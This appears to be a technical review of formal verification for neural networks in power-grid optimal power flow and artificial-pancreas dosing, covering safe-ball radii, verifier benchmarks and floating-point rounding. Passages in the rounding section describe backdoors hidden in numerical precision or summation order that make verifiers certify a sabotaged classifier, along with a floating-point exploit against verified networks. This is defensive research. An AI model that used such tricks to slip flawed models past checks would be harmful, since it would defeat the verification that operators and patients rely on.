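Solving an optimal power flow problem means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while staying within the limits on generators, lines and voltages. The AC version uses the full nonlinear physics of the grid, which the DC version simplifies to a linear model. Engineers measure a grid's size by its number of buses, or connection points.

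A solver can take too long when an operator wants to examine thousands of scenarios, so researchers train networks on solved examples. Some predict generator settings. Others classify an operating point as secure or insecure, usually by the N−1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single line.

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) say they were the first to prove properties of neural networks used in power systems. Their first example is a nine-bus grid with an added wind farm. The classifier has four inputs: the outputs of two generators, a demand between 0 and 200 MW, and wind power between 0 and 300 MW. The third generator makes up the difference between supply and demand, so its output follows from these inputs. The network has three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and classified 98.3% of test points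 correctly.

Researchers used a mixed-integer encoding to solve both the fixed-radius check and the nearest-violation problem five years before LEVIS. A violation here is an input that the network classifies differently.

One nearest-violation search used a centre at the lowest value of every input, with each input scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network was pruned, with 80% of its weights set to zero, and its output stays "safe" in a cube that reaches 0.327 along each axis. In physical units, demand can be up to 65 MW and wind up to 98 MW, as long as the two generators stay in the lowest 32.7% of their ranges. The cube covers only 1.1% of the input domain by volume, but an operator can understand it at once.

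Heavy sampling of the grid model put the true limit at 0.317, so the cube seems to include some insecure operating points that the network classifies as safe. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the network's classifications.

Pruning the network cut the solve time from 473 seconds to about two, while test accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%.

### A range for each input is not the range of all inputs

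Another test was to find the highest wind power at which the network still classifies some operating point as safe. The true limit is 277.5 MW, or 92.5% of the wind farm's maximum. For the original network, the solver first returned 97.4%, with demand and the output of two generators set to zero. Each input was within its own range, but the combination was impossible because the third generator would have had to absorb nearly all the wind power.

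Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis fixed this by adding the third generator's limits as a linear constraint on the inputs, which lowered the answer to 90.3%. The same constraint can enlarge a safe ball, because the solver no longer stops at violations that can't happen. The certificate then covers only the part of the ball that satisfies the constraint.

The effect was larger on a grid with 162 buses, where the classifier had 17 inputs and 400 ReLUs. The network classified every input as insecure within a distance of 0.594 from zero generation without the constraint, and within 0.652 with it. The true distance to the nearest secure point is 0.662. Computing the 0.652 figure took 22 seconds on the pruned network, while the solver had not returned a result for the original network after 50 minutes.

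A small change in the inputs can move a grid across its real security boundary, so a nearby change of classification isn't always a mistake. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a conventional solver to check whether the network was wrong at each such point. After they added 1,152 misclassified points to the training data for the nine-bus grid, test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points for which an input change of up to 10% led to a wrong answer fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

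### Checking 68 generators at once

Specialised verifiers can handle larger grids. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) trained a network with 1,000 ReLUs to predict generator settings for a 300-bus grid under the DC model. Each demand could vary independently by up to 25% from its usual value. The predicted settings for all 68 generators had to stay below their upper limits.

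This would normally take 68 separate checks. Chevalier and colleagues replaced them with one by adding layers that compute the smallest margin. For two margins x and y,

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

With margins of 12 and 5, for example, this gives 12 − 7 = 5. Repeating this step on pairs of margins reduces 68 margins to one, using 67 extra ReLUs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then only has to show that this one number is never negative.

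In under six seconds, α,β-CROWN found demands that caused a violation, and it still found a violation when Chevalier and colleagues raised every limit by 10%. With the limits raised by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists. The general-purpose solver Gurobi hadn't finished that check after an hour.

So the network fails over its intended range, and the proof holds only for generators 20% larger than the real ones. An operator who can't enlarge the generators would want to know how far demand can move before the network violates the real limits. This distance is the radius of the largest safe ball around the usual demands. Bisection with the same verifier could estimate it in a few minutes if every check were this fast.

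These verifiers require a box or a ball as the input region, so they can't include a constraint like the third generator's limits. Chevalier and colleagues derive a way to include linear constraints, but they tested it only on a four-bus grid and a network with four ReLUs.

### Training networks to have smaller violations

The AC problem is harder because voltages and power flows depend on each other nonlinearly. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied grids with 57 to 793 buses and let each demand vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

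They compared two designs. A "power" network predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than solving the full problem, while the power networks were only 40 to 140 times faster. A verifier can also check every limit in the voltage design, but it can't check the line-flow limits in the power design because those flows come from a solver whose output no verifier can bound.

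Giraud and colleagues trained each network twice, the second time with a penalty on the worst violation that linear bounds allow over the whole demand range. They then used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation, bisecting over the size of the violation while keeping the input region fixed.

The table gives these bounds in per-unit values, which are multiples of a reference quantity. Normal voltage is close to 1. The generator columns apply to the power networks, and the voltage columns apply to the voltage networks.

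| Buses | Generator output, ordinary training | Generator output, with penalty | Voltage, ordinary training | Voltage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2.37 | 1.31 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 6.06 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 29.73 | 16.50 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 38.86 | 4.11 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The penalty lowered the generator bounds by 44% to 89% according to the paper's table, though its text gives a minimum of 55%. The bound reached zero for a few limits, including all line flows on the 57-bus grid.

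In most cases, Giraud and colleagues prove only that the violation is no larger than a bound well above zero, although they write that they "successfully verify all operational constraints". A voltage error of 0.35 would be very serious on a real grid, and they acknowledge that the error may need to be lower before anyone uses such a network.

The true worst case may be much milder than the values in the table. On 5,000 test samples, none of the power networks exceeded a generator's active power limit. The verifier had 100 or 300 seconds for each bound, so loose bounds may account for some of the remaining violation. But the test samples resembled normal operation, where demands tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.75), while the verified range includes cases where demand is at 60% in half the grid and 100% in the other half. A violation in such a case would still be a real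 error by the network, even if those demands never occur in practice.

Giraud and colleagues also shrank the demand range from both ends, towards 80% of nominal. With each demand measured as a fraction of its nominal value, each smaller range is an ℓ∞ ball around 80%. For the power networks, nearly all violations shrank almost to zero, and at most 5% of the original bound remained. This is close to a search for the largest safe ball, except that they tracked how the violation fell rather than solving for the radius at which it disappears. For the voltage networks, the violation bounds stayed large even over very small ranges, which they attribute to the nonlinear formulas.

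### What the nine-bus certificate means

The LEVIS result for the nine-bus grid starts from a point instead of a range. Chehade and colleagues found an ℓ∞ radius of 16.24 MW around the usual demands, so the demands can be anywhere in these ranges at the same time:

| Demand | Training range | Certified range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 112.5 to 137.5 MW | 108.8 to 141.2 MW |
| Second | 81 to 99 MW | 73.8 to 106.2 MW |
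| Third | 90 to 110 MW | 83.8 to 116.2 MW |

The certificate extends past the training data by 3.7, 7.2 and 6.2 MW.

A change of 16.24 MW is 13% of the first demand and 18% of the second. A box that lets every demand vary by 13% fits inside the certified cube, so it is safe. At a little over 18%, the box contains the whole cube and the nearest violation. The network therefore first breaks a limit somewhere between 13% and 18%, above the 10% changes it was trained for. It would have failed the 25% test that Chevalier and colleagues gave their 300-bus network.

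The property behind the certificate is also fairly weak, because it requires only that each predicted output stay within its generator's limits. A network that always output 65, 130 and 65 MW, the middle of each generator's range, would meet this requirement for every possible demand and so have an unlimited safe radius, even though it would leave the grid 55 MW short at the usual demands.

An engineer can get the same property without verification. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp a generator setting, replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest one inside. With clamping, the nine-bus network would always stay within its output limits, so its preimage would be the entire domain. But clamping can hide a power shortfall. If the network sets the first generator to 110 MW and clamping reduces this to 100 MW, another generator has to supply the missing 10 MW.

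For these reasons, the certificate does not prove that the predicted settings are cheap or even workable. A stronger requirement would keep total generation within, say, 2 MW of total demand. In the DC model, this adds two linear inequalities, and limits on line flows are also linear, so both fit the mixed-integer program that Chehade and colleagues already use. The added constraints could not increase the radius, and the radius would be zero if the network misses the balance by more than 2 MW at the usual demands. Proving that the settings are nearly the cheapest is harder, because the solver would have to compare each prediction with the solution to a second optimisation problem.

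Total demand in the certified cube lies between 266 and 364 MW. The three generators can supply that much, so a correct answer is at least not ruled out anywhere in the cube.

### Glucose predictions and insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose, predicts how it will change, and pumps in insulin. Too little insulin damages organs over the years, and too much can cause a coma or death within hours. Kushner and colleagues, whose study is discussed next, explain that commercial devices can't raise glucose, so they can't counteract an overdose.

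In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) verified networks that predict future glucose from past glucose and insulin. They trained several of them on patient data from the at-home phase of a clinical trial. The networks had to predict lower glucose when given more insulin, with everything else equal.

A network that predicts blood glucose should not predict a higher level when only the insulin dose increases. This requirement compares two inputs, so a limit on the output can't express it. Networks can violate it because patients take large doses just before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. Meal records are unreliable and often missing from the network's inputs, so a network can learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on such a prediction might give insulin to someone whose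 glucose was already too low.

Kushner and colleagues bounded how each network's prediction responds to insulin, over ranges inside the training data and increasingly far outside it. Networks trained in the standard way predicted accurately but violated the requirement. They also propose a way to train networks that satisfy it with little loss of accuracy. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) raises the same concern about data-driven models and builds physiological constraints into its own model.

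A made-up model shows what the distance to a violation could add here. Suppose the predicted glucose is

g − 10i + 25 ReLU(i − 4),

where g is the current glucose and i the insulin dose in units. Up to 4 units, each extra unit lowers the prediction by 10. Above 4 units, each extra unit raises it by 15. A check over doses from 0 to 10 fails. A nearest-violation search from a dose of 1 unit would report a margin of 3 units, so a device could still use the model for small doses.

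Choosing the input region is difficult in this field because clinical limits describe where glucose should end up. The limits also vary between papers. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), which gives a controller with a safety proof, uses 70 to 180 mg/dL, while *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses 4 to 11 mmol/L, or about 72 to 198 mg/dL. Neither range contains the other, so a proof for one doesn't carry over.

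The inputs also include a history of readings and doses. If each reading may take any value in its range, the region includes histories that jump between extremes every few minutes, which no patient could produce. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* uses data to define many small regions instead of one large one. Its method picks a few representative samples, divides the state space around them, and computes bounds that the network must satisfy in each part. A wrapper then enforces the bounds, much like the clamp on a generator. One of the paper's three case studies is an artificial pancreas.

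For images, including medical scans, the range of possible pixel values is fixed but far too wide to be useful, so someone has to choose how much each scan may change. Measured scanner noise could justify a small radius. But a ball around one scan poorly captures the effect of using a different machine or of the patient moving, since these change many pixels together by large amounts.

### Putting different units on one scale

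An invented dosing rule shows how much a ball depends on the units of its inputs. The rule uses the glucose reading g in mg/dL and its trend t in mg/dL per minute:

dose = ReLU(0.01(g − 120) + 0.2t).

The dose must not exceed 0.5 units. At g = 140 and t = 0 it is 0.2, so a violation requires 0.01Δg + 0.2Δt > 0.3. An ℓ∞ ball lets both inputs change by up to the same number r, so the largest safe ball has 0.21r = 0.3, or r = 1.43. That is a tiny error in the reading, in mg/dL, but a large one in the trend, in mg/dL per minute. If we write the reading in mmol/L and leave the trend alone, the largest ball allows errors of 14.2 mg/dL and 0.79 mg/dL per minute, so the certificate changes even though the rule and the patient are the same.

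We can fix this by dividing the change in each input by an amount that matters in practice. If the reading can be wrong by 15 mg/dL and the trend by 0.5 mg/dL per minute, we measure distance as the larger of |Δg|/15 and |Δt|/0.5. The condition becomes 0.15r + 0.1r = 0.3, so r = 1.2. The dose stays within its limit even if both errors are 20% larger than expected (18 mg/dL and 0.6 mg/dL per minute).

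Chevalier and colleagues rescale any box of inputs into an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. They subtract the midpoint of each input's range and divide by half its width, so every input runs from −1 to 1. An extra linear layer at the front of the network converts the scaled inputs back. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis instead divide by the full range of each input, so their value of 0.327 corresponds to 65 MW of demand but 98 MW of wind.

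Scaling weakens the claim that balls need no input range. Checking whether the scaled radius is at least 1 is the same as verifying the box of expected errors. To choose the scales, an engineer needs to know how large the errors are relative to one another, which is nearly everything needed to write down a fixed region. Using a ball only saves them from choosing the region's overall size.

### A margin around the present state

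Computing a ball around the present state can still be useful when that state keeps changing. A grid operator might want to know how far today's demands are from the first violation, and a medical device might need to check whether sensor error could make the next dose dangerous. A fixed-region check answers the second question with yes or no. The ball's radius also shows whether the margin is shrinking, as when it falls from 1.2 to 1.05 in an hour.

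*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, already solves a related problem in real time. It uses mixed-integer optimisation to choose insulin doses from a neural model's predictions. The solver holds the patient's past readings fixed and searches over doses, which amounts to looking for a good point in one slice of the preimage. Searching from that point for the nearest violation would also give the tolerance for errors in the readings.

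The state has to include insulin already in the body. According to Kushner and colleagues, insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and act for more than seven hours. Two patients with the same glucose reading may therefore face very different risks, and a ball defined over glucose alone would not distinguish them.

The delay also limits what a device can do once its margin is gone. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the fallback for a neural insulin controller can only stop the pump, so it has to take over while stopping is still enough. In simulation, the first controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none, but this does not prove that the retrained controller is safe. The device could use a safe ball to determine when to switch, but only if the requirement covers the hours after the pump stops as well as the next dose.

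## What a certificate leaves unproved

A device that uses a safe ball to decide when to switch relies on a proof about a mathematical function. But the device's program only approximates that function, its readings may be slightly wrong, and the proof doesn't describe the larger system in which the program runs.

### Rounding in the deployed program

Many networks run in float32, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold. The error is usually small, but it grows with the size of the numbers. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, float32 can represent only even whole numbers.

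Suppose someone rewrites the small network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 as

(2²⁴ + ReLU(x₁)) + ReLU(x₂) − 2²⁴ − 1.

In exact arithmetic, the output at (0.9, 0.9) is still 0.8. In float32, the first addition gives 16,777,216.9, which rounds back to 16,777,216. The second 0.9 is lost in the same way, so the program outputs −1, a violation. If the program adds the two inputs first, their sum of 1.8 rounds up to 2 when added to 16,777,216, and the output is 1. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies well inside the square [0.5, 2]², and the proof that this square is safe is still correct for exact arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the float32 program.

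Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this effect into an attack in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added a few units that sum very large and very small numbers. The sum depends on the precision or the order in which the computer adds. When the sum matches a chosen trigger, the network shifts its answer, and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

They ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They also ran the three order-sensitive networks in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

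| Trigger | Settings that set it off | Verifiers that noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | float32 or float64, as designed | 0 of 8 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Order1 worked normally on single images but failed on batches of ten when run with one library on an ordinary processor. When a verifier missed a trigger, it typically certified 94 to 97 of the first 100 test images.

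No setting triggered Order3, so its failure is possible but has not been observed. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. They also acknowledge that their hidden units have conspicuously large weights, although an attacker could disguise them.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, since it would only prove more about f. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation covers the program if the order of operations, precision and rounding are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. However, *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations across different hardware, notes that fixing them slows computation and takes engineering work.

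Another option is to analyse the program's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. Six of them gave at least one wrong verdict. The best run without a wrong verdict, by ESBMC, decided 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

Rounding seems to be a much smaller problem for untampered networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary float32 image classifiers, Murray found them only at ℓ₂ radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none at the radii people use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

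Murray then added a million to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he found another image within the certified radius that the program classified differently. The same change invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%, on a classifier of small photographs. Rounding is therefore a greater concern for someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier than for someone who trained their own.

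### Why the surface of a ball is the weak point

Rounding affects both approaches, but it is a bigger problem for a ball extended to the nearest violation. The lowest output in such a ball is zero by construction, so even a tiny rounding error can make it negative. A region chosen in advance usually has some slack. Murray gives this slack as one reason his search found nothing at the usual radii.

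Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show what can happen without slack. They kept the radius fixed and changed an image's brightness until MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, could only just prove the region safe. They then took an input in that region whose output was almost negative and made tiny random changes to it until the real program misclassified it. This worked against every implementation of the network they attacked. Jia and Rinard had to search for such regions, but a nearest-violation method produces one whenever it succeeds.

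Mixed-integer solvers add their own errors because they allow constraints to be violated by a small tolerance. Suppose a solver treats a binary variable a as zero whenever it is below 10⁻⁵. In the big-M encoding, the output y of an inactive ReLU must satisfy y ≤ ua, so with u = 100 it can be almost 0.001 instead of 0. The solver can then report violations that don't exist, which can make the ball slightly too small.

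The tolerance for stopping can make the ball too large. If the solver stops when its upper and lower bounds on the distance agree to within 0.01%, and we use the upper bound as the radius, the nine-bus radius of 16.24 MW could be 0.0016 MW too large. Using the lower bound avoids this error, but not the rounding inside the solver. (LEVIS's faster method has no proved lower bound to fall back on, only a measured gap of 0.004.)

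### Subtracting a proved error

A ball can allow for rounding if we can bound the rounding error. Suppose we have proved that the program's output differs from the exact output by at most E everywhere in the ball. We then look for the nearest input where f(x) < E instead of f(x) < 0. Within that distance, the exact output is at least E, so the program's output is at least zero.

For the original small network around (1, 1), this barely reduces the radius. The sum of the inputs is at most 3 in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so float32 rounds it by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the radius falls by half that amount. In the rewritten version, the error at (0.9, 0.9) is 1.8, while the exact output at the centre is 1. No ball around (1, 1) passes the test with such a large E, and none should, because the program outputs −1 at the centre.

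Murray proves a version of this for Lipschitz certificates. If the program's output at the centre c is f̂(c), a ball of radius r is safe when

f̂(c) − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits the rounding error at the centre, and is needed because the certifier starts from the computed output. Lr is the most the exact output can fall across the ball, and E₂ limits the rounding error anywhere in the ball. To find E₁ and E₂, Murray works through the layers, since each can amplify the error it receives and add some of its own. He also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

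His error limit holds for any order in which the computer adds up a layer's products, so it covers the variation that the order attacks exploit, but the format must still be known. On fully connected networks, the check takes milliseconds per input, and on all but one of the tasks tested it certified nearly as many correctly classified inputs as the exact-arithmetic version. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

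An arbitrary safety margin offers no such guarantee. If we halve the radius of the square around (1.25, 1.25), it still contains (0.9, 0.9), where the rewritten program fails. Shrinking the ball can also fail because the output may be close to zero even far from the surface. The earlier network g outputs exactly zero for every x ≤ 0, so any negative error could break the requirement there, however small the ball is. A larger Lipschitz constant doesn't solve the problem either, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

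### Testing verifiers on regions known to be safe

Verifiers can also have bugs, which are hard to find because most benchmarks have no known answers. When nobody finds a violation in a competition problem, the organisers assume that the region is safe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 problems where the region is safe by design.

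One of their nine constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both be zero. A one-input example is

max(ReLU(x + 0.1), ReLU(0.1 − x)).

The two arguments always add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more, and the output never falls below 0.1. But each ReLU is zero for some x between −1 and 1, so a verifier that treats them separately can't rule out an output of zero.

In another construction, the first layers map the whole region to a single point, so the rest of the network can be any size without affecting the answer. A third construction computes the distance to the nearest violation with a mixed-integer program and uses a ball whose radius is between 50% and just under 100% of that distance.

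Each tool had ten minutes per problem.

| Tool | Proved safe | False violation | Timeout or no answer | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

All eight wrong answers are false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't make an unsafe region look safe. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some tools reported violations in balls with 99.9% of the exact radius.

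The 31 exact-radius problems also suggest how well a verifier could check a ball from LEVIS. NeuralSAT proved 27 of them safe and α,β-CROWN only 19, although the networks had just 50 inputs and two hidden layers.

Troxell and colleagues found a more serious error when they separately tested balls that were slightly too large. One popular verifier, which they don't name, classified some of these unsafe balls as safe. It checked the ways of breaking the requirement one after another but reported only the last result, so it could lose a violation it had already found. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

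Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. The exact radii come from a solver that has tolerances. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a violation from 50 starting points and found none, which is good evidence that none exists but doesn't prove it.

### Meeting the requirement, being correct and being safe

Even if the arithmetic and the verifier are both sound, a certificate proves only that the network's output meets the stated requirement. If a traffic-light classifier wrongly labels the image at the centre of a ball "red", a certificate for that label guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball. Murray therefore reports the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

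Even a correct label doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and 45 metres on a wet road where it can brake only half as hard. If the network correctly reports red 40 metres before the line, the car stops in time on the dry road but crosses the line on the wet one.

Claims beyond the certificate need evidence from outside the network. Showing that an output is correct requires a reference for the right answer, such as labelled images or a conventional power-flow solver. To show that the car is safe, we need a model of the car, the brakes and the road, and some reason to believe that the model is accurate.

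Both approaches have this limitation, but a large ball makes it easier to overlook. An engineer who chooses a region should have some reason to think the requirement is right everywhere in it. When a ball extends past the training data, as it does on the nine-bus grid, nobody has judged whether the requirement is right in the outer part.

### Knowing that the input is in the set

If a certificate concerns only the network's output, it applies to whatever numbers the network receives, even from a faulty sensor. Measurement accuracy matters when the certificate is about the true state of a system. Murray's theorem, for example, assumes the input is exact, so it doesn't cover sensor error.

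The one-position controller with gusts was certain to land in the target [−0.5, 0.5] from any true position in [−0.8, 0.8]. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, a reading of 0.75 no longer guarantees this, because the true position could be 0.85. The controller acts on the reading and moves the system by −0.375, and a gust can add 0.1, so the next position could be 0.575, outside the target. In general, the next position can differ from half the reading by up to 0.2, so only readings between −0.6 and 0.6 are safe, which shortens the usable interval by a quarter.

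Measurement error matters most for small balls. Half of LEVIS-β's 52 balls on the nine-bus network have a radius of 0.42 MW or less. If the demand meters could be wrong by 0.5 MW, even a reading at the exact centre of one of these balls couldn't confirm that the true demands were inside it.

An engineer can include sensor error in a fixed region before running the verifier. If the region covers every state the system can reach, nobody needs to check whether the current state is inside it, but a collection of balls that leaves gaps requires that check every time.
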